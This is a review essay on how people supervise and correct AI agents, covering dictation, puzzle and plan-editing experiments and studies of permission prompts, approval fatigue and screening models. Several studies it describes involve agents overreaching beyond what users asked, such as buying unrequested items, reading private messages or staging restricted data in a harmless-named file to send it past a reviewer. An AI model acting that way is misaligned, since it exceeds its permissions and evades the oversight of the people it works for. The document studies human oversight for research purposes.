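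These tutors corrected shallow errors first, whether they used pen and paper or software. They later got to the deep errors, but a reviewer who ran out of time or patience after one pass would not. The researchers chose professionals partly because less experienced writers tend to look only at syntax. If a study of agents finds that people mostly fix shallow errors, it needs a comparison group before anyone can attribute that pattern to the one-key control.

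The tutors also made their own shortcuts. One defined "WC" as "word choice" and wrote it wherever that problem came up. Comments about the whole essay were more awkward to make because the tools attached comments to particular places. A tutor who objected to the tone would typically comment on the first example and tell the student to look for others. An agent given such a comment might fix only that example.

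The biggest obstacle to applying these findings to agents is that a reviewer normally reads the whole document, but an agent's supervisor often reads only part of the work. Suppose there are ten structural problems, and commenting by microphone raises the share of noticed problems that people mention from half to all. A reviewer who notices eight will mention eight instead of four, while a supervisor who notices two will mention two instead of one, and the other eight will stay in the work either way.

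### Choosing how to fix a misheard word

In the comment experiments, the researchers decided which medium people could use. But users of an agent can usually choose between several ways to correct it, and they may not choose the one that takes the least effort overall. The best early evidence on this comes from dictation software. In *Multimodal error correction for speech user interfaces*, Suhm, Myers and Waibel (2001) had 15 people read newspaper sentences aloud to a program that got about a quarter of the words wrong, then tap each wrong word and correct it. Each participant used four versions of the program, which offered different ways to make corrections.

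They corrected 6.6 words a minute with a keyboard and mouse, 4.8 with a mixture of speech and pen, and 2.7 when respeaking (saying the word again) was the main method. To explain such differences, Suhm and colleagues modelled the time needed to correct a word as

$$\text{time per corrected word}=\frac{\text{overhead}+R\times\text{input time}}{\text{chance that an attempt works}}$$

The overhead is the time to plan the correction and choose a method. *R* is the recognition time relative to the input time, and it equals 1 if the program finishes as soon as the person does. Dividing by the chance of success accounts for repeated attempts, because a method that works a third of the time takes three attempts on average.

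Saying a word took about 1.3 seconds, and writing it by hand took 3.3. But respeaking had an overhead of 5.4 seconds and an *R* of 2.6, and only 36% of attempts worked in the data used to fit the model, which works out to about 24 seconds per corrected word. The same calculation gives 11 seconds for handwriting.

The table shows how often each method worked across all participants and how often people used it when they had both speech and a pen. The times in the last column come from the model.

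| Method | Chance that an attempt works | Share of corrections | Time per corrected word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a list | 24% | 21% | Not comparable, since people try it once |
| Respeaking | 35% | 28% | 24 seconds |
| Handwriting | 75% | 35% | 11 seconds |
| Spelling aloud | 82% | 14% | 10 seconds |
| Typing | 87% | Only in the keyboard version | 7 seconds |

People initially preferred respeaking for their first attempt at a correction. As respeaking kept failing, they moved towards spelling and handwriting. Afterwards, they still said they would prefer respeaking if it were as accurate as the other methods. Suhm and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was a general preference or arose because the participants had just been dictating.

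Participants responded to accuracy, but they weren't very good at finding the best method. They used spelling aloud least, even though it was at least as accurate as handwriting and took about the same time. They also learned slowly. Suhm and colleagues compared accuracy with use in roughly 20-minute blocks of 40 corrections. By the third block, people for whom spelling worked relatively well were using it more. The overall trend towards accurate methods was in the expected direction but wasn't statistically significant.

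A short message to an agent may appeal to people for the same reason respeaking does. It takes a few seconds, and they only find out later how much time the failed attempts take. But failures are much easier to learn from in dictation, because the wrong word appears on the screen seconds later. The finance assistant might wait 25 minutes for a rebuilt report and then not notice that the agent had misunderstood the correction. People like this could keep using a poor method of correction for a long time.

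Corrections also became less likely to work when people repeated the same method, whether respeaking, spelling or writing the word, and more likely to work when they switched methods. By analogy, a user whose written correction has failed twice might do better to edit the plan than to rephrase the message. But I expect the effect to be weaker with agents, because a language model can use the earlier messages to infer what the person means.

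One version of the program highlighted words it had low confidence in, to help people notice errors. It correctly classified words as right or wrong 89% of the time. People corrected 4.1 words a minute with the highlighting and 4.8 without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so there was no sign that the highlighting helped.

Speech recognition has improved so much since 2001 that the times and accuracies are now mostly of historical interest. A more basic limit on applying the experiment to agents is that Suhm and colleagues told participants to correct every error, and every method was a way of replacing the same wrong words. The results are good evidence about how people choose a correction method, but they can't show which errors people would have left alone.

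### When a slow undo helps

In the worked example with one shallow and one deep error, an easier correction did harm only if it drew attention away from deep errors. Experiments with puzzles suggest it could also do harm by making people take less care to avoid mistakes they can easily undo.

O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, made only the undo command harder to use in a puzzle whose pieces slide and jump. People planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves. They did the same in the eight-puzzle, in which eight tiles slide around a three-by-three grid, when the program locked for a while after every move. A third experiment found the same effects of the lockout in an office administration task.

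A year earlier, the same two researchers had varied the effort of making a move in the eight-puzzle by having some people press a single key and others type a string of characters. Typing led to more planning and fewer moves, according to Morgan and Patrick's *Paying the price works* (2013). This makes sense if people use the screen to think. They can try a move and see what happens when moves are easy to make and reverse, but working out the consequences beforehand takes less effort when moves are slow.

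Morgan and Patrick gave 36 students Tower of Hanoi problems and varied the effort of looking at the goal. In these problems, a person moves disks between three pegs to match a target arrangement. They can move only one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. One group could always see the target. A second group had to move the mouse to uncover it, which took about half a second there and back. For the third group, uncovering it took another 2.5 seconds.

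Students who had to wait to see the target needed 18.2 moves on average, where the minimum was 15. Those who only had to move the mouse to see it needed 21.7, and those who could always see it needed 22.7. The students who had to wait solved half of the problems perfectly, compared with 22% and 13% for the other two groups. They took no longer to finish, even counting the waits. The delay added only about three seconds per problem because they looked at the target once or twice and then remembered it.

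In a second experiment, with 54 students, Morgan and Patrick interrupted half of the problems for 10 seconds. Of their 9 interrupted problems, students who had to wait for the target resumed an average of 6.3 without looking at it again, compared with 1.9 for students who only had to move the mouse. This could matter for people who do other work while an agent runs, although their interruptions are much longer. Morgan and Patrick acknowledge that the delay may have helped by giving the students time to think.

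These results challenge the assumption that an easier correction is always better. However, the puzzle solvers made the mistakes themselves, bore the effort of undoing them, and could avoid them by thinking ahead. When an agent does the work, its user can plan ahead mainly by writing better instructions or reading the agent's plan more carefully. The students also had to solve each Tower of Hanoi problem before going on to the next, so they had to fix their errors even when it was a nuisance, whereas the finance assistant can send the report with the error still in it.

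A slow rollback could therefore encourage someone using an agent to prevent errors but discourage them from fixing the ones that remain. The puzzle experiments could detect only the first effect.

Prevention is especially valuable for hidden errors. Suppose the finance assistant handles twenty expense reports, and hasty instructions lead the agent to make 16 visible errors and 8 hidden ones. Careful instructions halve both numbers. The assistant fixes every visible error but notices and fixes only a quarter of the hidden ones. The assistant writes careful instructions when rollback is slow, to avoid needing it, but hasty ones when rollback is quick, so quick rollback leaves 6 hidden errors unfixed instead of 3.

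| | Slow rollback, careful instructions | Quick rollback, hasty instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Visible errors made | 8 | 16 |
| Hidden errors made | 4 | 8 |
| Visible errors fixed | 8 | 16 |
| Hidden errors fixed | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden errors left in the reports | 3 | 6 |

Hidden errors make up one in nine of the fixes in both columns, and the assistant is equally good at noticing them, but twice as many hidden errors reach head office when rollback is quick. The final reports are therefore worse, even though the mix of fixes is the same and there is no crowding out. Someone who looked only at the record of corrections might think the assistant did better with quick rollback, because it fixed twice as many errors.

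The example leaves out the time saved by writing hasty instructions, and it assumes that a quick rollback leads people to write them. The puzzle experiments make this assumption plausible, but their participants didn't instruct an agent.

Even if the problem does occur, deliberately slowing rollback may be a poor remedy. *The influence of goal-state access cost on planning during problem solving* (Waldron, Patrick and Duggan, 2011) imposed the same 2.5-second wait on people solving two other kinds of puzzle. According to Morgan and Patrick, they planned more before acting but didn't need fewer moves. In the harder puzzle, they looked at the target about 12 times per problem and spent about 37 seconds getting to see it. Morgan and Patrick suggest that the target may have been too much to remember. A company's accounting rules are probably also hard to remember, unlike the positions of four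 disks on three pegs.

Forcing people to plan doesn't seem to work well. In *Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead*, Chambers (2006) required people to enter three moves at a time in the eight-puzzle. Their performance didn't improve and may have got worse. But a scoreboard that rewarded planning further ahead led to more efficient solutions with no increase in total time. Chambers also slowed the computer's responses in puzzles about pouring water between jars. This helped, but less than the earlier methods of encouraging planning, because people adapted to the delay.

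*Now Check Your Input* (Gould, Cox and colleagues, 2016) found that brief lockouts encourage people to check their work, but longer ones encourage them to switch to another task. A 25-minute wait for an agent to rebuild a report is much longer than a lockout of a few seconds, so the assistant will probably spend it doing something else.

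## Experiments on approving, refusing and stopping an agent's actions

Refusing an action or stopping an agent takes a single key press. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, people still let through a large share of the errors they could have stopped this way, including some in plain view. This suggests that people don't leave errors alone mainly because corrections are hard to put into words.

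### One dangerous command among many prompts

For its August 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The AI model that reviews actions in Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

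The model blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the model allowed. Both stopped another 137, and neither stopped the other 110. If the testers had reviewed only the commands the model allowed, and had made the same decisions, they would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

The command was a shallow error that a single key press could stop. But approving it also took one key press and let the work continue, while refusing it might have meant waiting for the agent to try something else. Even a very easy veto can therefore take slightly more effort than letting the error through.

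Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which users "stop paying close attention to what they are approving", as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) puts it. Alternatively, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least carefully from the start.

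Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses, though. If testers had refused at the early rate of 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and 874 would still have gone through. The testers may have arrived with a habit of approving, since users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary work.

The testers had no personal stake in the project, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show whether a few people usually catch such commands or many people occasionally do. Anthropic doesn't report whether the testers who approved the command had read it, or how many safe commands the model would have blocked in the same sessions.

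Anthropic published the figures in an article announcing that automatic mode would become the default, so it had a stake in how the comparison came out. The commands were also the kind its model is designed to block. That is a reason to be careful with the 89%, but it gives less reason to doubt that testers missed most of the commands.

### Fewer prompts, and rules written in advance

If frequent prompts wear people out, fewer prompts should lead to better decisions. Yan (2026) tried two ways of reducing the number of prompts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The preregistered study had 113 participants, none of whom worked in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, all described in plain language. Eleven were required for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven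 were overreach: actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

Some participants approved or refused each action individually. For others, a screening model automatically allowed eight required actions and left the remaining ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The rest wrote four rules before the day began, covering spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them, or require the assistant to ask first.

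| | Approve every action | Screening model | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

None of the designs blocked much required work. Participants who decided on every action blocked 5.9% of it, and those with the screening model blocked 3.1%. In the group with rules, "never" rules blocked 11 of the 385 required actions. Participants' ratings of how hard the process felt and how much control they had didn't differ reliably between the designs.

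The screening model is a fairly good test of whether fewer prompts help. Everyone who used it saw the same seven overreach prompts as the people who approved every action, but only three other prompts instead of eleven. They spent longer on each prompt (about 12 seconds instead of 8), partly because the model had removed easy ones, but they stopped no more of the overreach. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause fatigue, so this doesn't contradict the decline that Anthropic found after 50.

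Participants who wrote rules stopped the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than those who had to approve each action, after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also stopped 14.5 points less than the screening model, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added some participants to the rules group after the original random assignment, but the results were similar without them.

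Participants mostly used the rules to postpone decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved much of what the assistant asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically. A "never" rule for private information would have stopped two kinds of overreach without blocking any required work, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" instead. That choice was reasonable at the time, because they didn't know what the assistant would request.

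Yan couldn't determine why people with rules approved so much. Those who objected most to an action may have forbidden it in advance, which would leave more permissive people answering the prompts. But the group stopped the least overreach even when the actions blocked by "never" rules are counted, so this can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people assumed that a request that got through their own rules had already passed some kind of check.

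Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Among participants who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, and only 21% let it announce their trip publicly. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would probably be glad of it. Excluding the call, these participants approved 32% of the overreach instead of 40%.

Participants' earlier answers are better evidence of mistakes. Before the simulated day, they said which actions an assistant should never take. In the rules group, the assistant later made 56 requests to do something the participant had ruled out, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, but it is at least as likely that they found it easier to rule out an action in a questionnaire than to refuse it when prompted.

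### What the prompt leaves out

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 agent systems and found that most ask people to approve single commands or calls. A person can read such a request carefully and still lack the information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

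In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied a version of this problem in which a request breaks the user's instructions only because of what the agent did earlier. For example, a user might tell an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file with a harmless-looking name and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, but the file contains data the user didn't want sent. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. They distinguish it from a local violation, such as sending a file to a prohibited recipient, which can be recognised from the request itself.

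They showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which were violations. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
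| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| The same facts, with the relevant events linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

People approved less than half as many violations with the fullest prompt as with the short description, but took twice as long. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of organising those facts is less certain, because the adjusted improvement between the last two prompts was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. The study wasn't preregistered, and only 20 people saw each prompt.

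People approved cumulative violations more often than local ones (22 of 80, or 28%, against 7 of 40, or 18%), even when the prompt stated the combined effect. When a violation depended on how several steps connected, they approved 7 of 30 whether they saw the log or the linked version. A single sentence about the result may be too short to explain a long chain of events.

In ordinary use, fuller prompts could take reviewers longer and lead them to refuse more good actions. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of Codex, a second model reviewed 720 actions and refused seven. Suppose those seven were the only bad ones and a person reviewed all 720 with the accuracy and median times from this experiment. With short descriptions, the person would stop about three bad actions and wrongly refuse 59 good ones in 3.3 hours. With the fullest prompt, they would stop about five and wrongly refuse 101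 in 6.6 hours. Each extra bad action stopped would take about an hour and a half and lead to about 20 more wrong refusals. The real figures would probably differ, because people who see a bad request only once in a hundred prompts are likely to approve more of everything.

More context can also give people a reason to approve errors. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* who accepted an incorrect answer often justified this by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. Displays that emphasised the overall process made the problem worse.

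### Stopping an agent on a manipulative website

A veto applies to one proposed action, but a person can stop the agent without identifying which action is wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example by ticking a consent box in advance. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web agent, on eight others. Each of the 16 tasks had a different manipulative design.

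Participants supervised a recording of the agent, which they could pause. The study counted letting it play as approval and skipping the rest as disagreement. Averaged across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but by their own figures it improved results in ten, made no difference in four and worsened them in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a result by about nine percentage points.

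People often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This protected them from some manipulations that they never identified. Stopping an agent takes only a vague suspicion, which is an advantage over other corrections, but it leaves the work undone. The participants lost nothing by skipping a task, whereas a finance assistant who stops the agent still has to send head office a report.

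That difference in incentives may help explain why people were much more cautious here than in Anthropic's study. Skipping a recording ended a task that had no value to the participant, while refusing a command could delay a programming task that the tester was being paid to do. Skipping and refusing both took very little effort in the interface.

Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Participants said they had noticed no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Four said they looked only at the product the agent had selected, and so missed manipulative claims about the others. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, which often made them miss actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. The evidence that supervision increased workload comes from these interviews,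 so it doesn't show how large the increase was.

Avoidance of harmful default settings rose from 33% to 80%, and of trick questions from 46% to 82%. But supervisors avoided hidden information only 33% of the time and forced registration only 25%. Hidden information is hard to notice, while forced registration is obvious but familiar, and participants tended to accept it as normal.

Some of the improvement may be due to Operator, which Tang and colleagues chose because it was the best of six agents at avoiding manipulation. An agent in a recording also can't respond to a correction. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. The form of supervision had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on how well they corrected those actions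 once they were visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognized that a risky moment called for their judgment.

### Frequency, context and wording

Missing context is the best explanation for the cumulative violations that people approved, because approvals fell as Hossain and colleagues added facts to the prompt. It is a poor explanation for the commands in Anthropic's study, which were clearly dangerous as written. It doesn't fit Yan's results well either, since participants knew the day's tasks and could read what the assistant proposed to do.

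Frequent prompts may tire people, or people may stop expecting a bad prompt because nearly all are harmless. These two effects are easy to confuse. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session and refused 14% of these commands. In Yan's study, seven of the 18 prompts were overreach, and people who saw all 18 refused 60% of the overreach. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were violations, and people refused 45% of the violations even with the shortest prompt.

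This suggests people miss more bad actions when those actions are rare, but the studies differed in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence. Yan's screening model raised the share of overreach among the prompts from 39% to 70%, and people still didn't refuse more of it. Bad requests may have to become very rare before people stop looking for them. An experiment could settle this by giving everyone the same number of prompts and varying how many are bad.

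If refusals do fall as prompts accumulate, asking more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a reviewer who gets tired. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions. A selective system asks for approval 20 times, including for eight of the dangerous actions. The person refuses 17% of those eight, or 1.4 on average. A stricter system asks 200 times, including for all ten, but the tired person refuses only 5% of the ten, or 0.5 on average. The refusal rates come from Anthropic's study and the other numbers are made up. Both systems would let most of the dangerous actions through, which is a good reason not to rely on prompts alone.

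The decline in refusals resembles crowding out, because easy decisions seem to use up attention that people need for later ones. But the errors were all of the same kind, so the decline doesn't show whether prompts also distract people from deep errors.

The effect of wording is the least certain. Yan's participants read plain descriptions and refused far more than Anthropic's testers, who read commands, but none of these experiments changed only the wording. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, and very few noticed. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because a warning suggests that something is keeping watch. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and were easy to verify. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where the results also depended on how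 easy it was to check.

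## Experiments on editing plans and writing corrections

After refusing an action, people usually still have to edit the plan or write a correction. Researchers have built several interfaces that make this easier, mostly by letting people correct one step at a time, and have compared them with ordinary chat. People generally liked these interfaces and felt more in control, but it is much less clear that they fixed more errors.

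### Shorter corrections in a spreadsheet

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested PISTA, an agent that works inside Microsoft Excel. PISTA pauses after changing data or formulas, or after making a choice that affects later steps. It shows the formula with an explanation, and the person can write a scoped edit, a correction that applies to that step alone and leaves the rest as it was. If later steps depend on the edited one, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old version, so the person can compare the two or switch back.

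Sabouri and colleagues added the branches after an earlier trial in which eight people could already make scoped edits. All eight found this useful, but five hesitated to make an edit because they couldn't predict how it would change later steps.

In the main experiment, 16 people each did one task with PISTA and another with a plain version of the agent, which changed the spreadsheet directly and then summarised what it had done. Each task had five requirements. In one task, the agent had to calculate prices from a list on another sheet, summarise the costs and colour-code the results.

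| | Plain agent | PISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per prompt | 27.6 | 12.9 |
| Prompts per session | 4.00 | 3.18 or 2.19 |
| Issues detected per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Requirements met | 50% | 53% |

People wrote about 110 words of prompts per session with the plain agent and far fewer with PISTA. The paper gives two counts for PISTA, 41 and 28 words, and doesn't explain the difference. A statistical test reported with the lower count shows a significant reduction.

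One participant wrote 40 words to the plain agent, describing a formula, where to find the prices and which cells to ignore. With PISTA, the same person could write "apply the final price point formula for order 1 - 7". Many participants were also reluctant to send the plain agent a correction at all, because they worried it would redo everything and perhaps break the spreadsheet.

The detection figures work out to totals of about 34 issues with PISTA and 28 with the plain agent across all 16 people. Sabouri and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference. The count includes issues that the software flagged, and PISTA suggested questions and possible edits that the plain agent didn't. If the improvement is real, it may come more from the display and the suggestions than from the shorter corrections. The researchers also recorded how many issues people fixed but did not report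 the results.

The gain in requirements met was about 0.15 per task, too small to distinguish from chance. People did understand the agent's work better with PISTA. When asked to explain what the agent had done and why, they made 4.4 relevant points on average, compared with 2.9 for the plain agent. However, one participant said they trusted PISTA more and so felt less need to check thoroughly.

### Finding errors in a data analysis

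Unlike the spreadsheet study, *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) controlled which errors people encountered. It used six tasks that GPT-4 Turbo had failed every time in ten trial runs, each with two known issues. For example, when asked for the top-rated Nivea products, the model overlooked the company's sub-brands and failed to clean up the ratings column.

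The 18 participants, all experienced in Python, did two tasks with each of three interfaces. One was ordinary chat. Another, called Stepwise, showed the assumptions and code for one step at a time. The third, Phasewise, showed the assumptions for the whole task, then a plan, then the code. In Stepwise and Phasewise, people could edit the assumptions and code directly, while in chat they had to write another message. The participants knew that finding the model's mistakes was their job.

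In 13 of 36 attempts with chat, participants said they had finished while an issue remained. The same happened in 10 of 36 attempts with Phasewise and 8 of 36 with Stepwise. The editable interfaces had fewer of these cases, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Average times were also similar, at roughly 9 to 11 minutes.

When an issue remained, the experimenter gave a hint and the participant carried on. Participants eventually solved the task in 101 of the 108 attempts, including 35 of the 36 with chat. So once people knew about an error, having to describe the repair in chat rarely stopped them from fixing it. However, they couldn't choose to leave an error unfixed, which someone at work might do.

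Editable assumptions may also help people notice errors. One participant said that being able to edit the assumptions encouraged them to be more critical, whereas in chat they tended to accept the assumptions as given. In this case, an easy control drew attention to something fairly deep, the agent's assumptions, instead of crowding it out. But this is one person's account, and the difference in missed issues is too small to confirm it.

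### When a correction triggers a redo

In Stepwise and Phasewise, each part depended on the parts above it, so when someone edited an early assumption, the software regenerated everything below and discarded any edits they had made there. Participants therefore avoided some early edits. One said they couldn't make changes at the beginning because "everything underneath it will drop". Another worried about having to reread everything after each small change.

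This could discourage people from fixing deep errors in particular. Suppose the finance assistant spends ten minutes correcting individual cells in the expense report and then notices that the agent used the wrong accounting basis. Changing the basis would regenerate the rows and erase those corrections, so the assistant might adjust the totals by hand instead, or leave the report as it is. The assistant noticed both kinds of error, but the shallow corrections would have made the deep one require more effort.

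Kazemitabaar and colleagues learned about this from interviews and observation, and didn't count how many errors people left unfixed because of it. Still, it is fairly direct evidence that the effort of redoing work affects which correction people choose.

People may also check an agent's work earlier to avoid having to redo it. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that follows an editable plan to help researchers search and summarise papers. Some participants ran the plan one step at a time because if they found a mistake later, they would have to rerun the steps after it. In a study of *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a web agent from Microsoft, four of the 12 participants asked for a way to change a completed step and rerun the task from there.

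PISTA's branches solve part of this problem by preserving the old version. Fifteen of the 16 participants used them, more than used any other feature the paper lists. The experiment doesn't show whether having branches led people to correct more early errors.

### Effort, control and risk

PISTA made several changes at once, so it is hard to know which ones mattered. He, Kim and colleagues made a narrower comparison between two versions of AMBIPOM, the system that draws a plan as a graph. In the basic version, people could write feedback on the whole plan or edit the graph by hand. The full version also let them write feedback on a selected part of the plan, and merge or split steps by hand or with a language model's help.

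Thirteen people from an industrial research lab used each version to answer four questions, such as how far apart two award-winning basketball players were born. They started from plans that could contain errors. They answered correctly in 37 of 52 attempts with the basic version and 33 of 52 with the full version, which offered more ways to correct a plan. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the extra options lead to better plans.

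Participants did find the full version easier. They rated the mental effort of editing the graph at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.4 in the basic version, and the effort of writing feedback at 3.2, compared with 4.0. They took about eight minutes per question with either version, but performed about 45 operations with the full version and 30 with the basic one.

Feedback on the whole plan was easy to write, but the risk of damage made some participants wary of giving it. One compared it to "rolling a dice". With manual edits, they knew exactly what would change. Asking the model to merge or split particular steps was a popular compromise. Nobody named manual editing as their favourite method overall, but participants often used it to tidy up after the model made a larger change.

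Of the 178 messages participants wrote, 169 told the agent what to do, such as split a step or connect two others. Only nine described what was wrong and asked the agent to correct it. So people usually worked out the fix before writing. A shorter message saves little effort if most of the effort goes into diagnosis. Someone who knows only that a total looks too high may write nothing, although a capable agent could probably investigate from that alone.

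Participants also checked less as the sessions went on, which lasted between 70 and 171 minutes. Early on, they recalculated figures and inspected intermediate results. Later, they often accepted answers that looked plausible, which He, Kim and colleagues attribute to fatigue. This decline resembles the drop in refusals among Anthropic's testers, but the evidence for it is the researchers' observations rather than a count of missed errors. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the difference between the two versions, because about half the participants used each version first.

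### Which corrections work for which errors

A person can notice an error and write a good correction, but the error will remain if the agent can't carry out the correction. He, Kim and colleagues tested this separately, without human participants. They made 1,150 broken plans by introducing known errors into 200 correct ones. Each broken plan had an instruction describing exactly how to repair it. A language model then revised either the whole plan or a selected part.

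The researchers also ran the revised plans for 50 maths problems to see whether they gave the right answer. The table shows how often they did, leaving out revisions that the software couldn't fit back into the plan.

| Fault in the plan | Feedback on the whole plan | Feedback on a selected part | Selected part, with the whole plan visible to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing step | 86.0% | 12.8% | 37.8% |
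| A wrong description of a step | 86.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| A step assigned to the wrong agent | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| One step divided into two in sequence | 86.0% | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| One step divided into two in parallel | 76.0% | 2.0% | 40.0% |

Both methods repaired wrong descriptions, which are local faults, about equally well. Their success rates of 86% and 90% differ by only about two problems. Feedback on a selected part rarely repaired a missing step, which is a structural fault. With this kind of feedback, the model received only the selected steps and had to keep their existing connections to the rest of the plan. That probably explains most of the failures, because a new step often needs information from elsewhere in the plan.

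Some of the difference may come from the wording of the instructions, because those for the whole plan referred to steps by number, while those for a selected part just referred to the selection.

Even so, the results show how a correction channel can change which errors get fixed without changing which ones people notice. Suppose a set of plans had as many missing steps as wrong descriptions, and a person noticed and reported every one. Feedback on the whole plan would fix 86% of the errors, and half of those fixed would be missing steps. Feedback on a selected part would fix 51%, and only about one in eight of those fixed would be missing steps. The worked example with one shallow and one deep error couldn't produce this effect, because it assumed that every correction works.

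Participants in the user study had worried that feedback on the whole plan would damage parts that were right. In the benchmark, such feedback left 97% to 100% of the other steps unchanged, depending on the type of fault. Their worry may therefore have led them to avoid the method that worked best for structural errors. But the benchmark's instructions were exact, and a vaguer request from a real person might well do more damage.

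The researchers also tested 51 faulty plans that an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had produced by itself. GPT-5.4 wrote the feedback in place of a person. 20 of the 51 plans gave the right answer after feedback on the whole plan, but only one did after feedback on a selected part. These plans often had several connected faults, and GPT-5.4 had to find the faulty part before it could describe the repair.

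AMBIPOM kept everything outside the selection fixed, but not all scoped edits work this way. PISTA can regenerate later steps, which makes a structural repair more feasible but also means more redoing and more to check afterwards.

### Editing a plan or correcting its actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found a similar mismatch between controls and errors in an experiment with 248 people. Participants supervised an agent through six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent used GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model when the paper came out.

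The researchers divided participants into four groups. One could edit the agent's plan before it started, another could correct each action as the agent worked, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. The experiment therefore tested the effect of giving participants these controls, but not the effect of making the controls easier to use.

Three of the tasks show what each control could and couldn't do. In the first, the user wanted two currency exchanges, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it left out one of the exchanges. In the second, the plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. In the third, the plan for setting alarms was correct, and the agent usually followed it.

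| Share of tasks with a correct result | No control | Correct actions | Edit plan | Both controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

People who could only correct actions never got the currency exchange right, because they could not add the missing step. Editing the plan made no real difference in the trip task, because the error arose after planning. People needed the right control to fix the errors in these tasks, but having it was far from enough. Only about 14 of the 121 people who could edit the currency plan got a correct result, even though the interface had a button for splitting a step and the tutorial had explained that each step should contain one action.

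Most people probably didn't see anything wrong with the flawed plans. Between 79% and 97% of those who couldn't edit the plans said they trusted each of the three flawed ones. People who could edit were no better at judging which plans to trust. One participant wrote that they mostly left the default plans because "they looked fine". The plans were neatly numbered and covered most of what the user had asked for, so their flaws were easy to miss.

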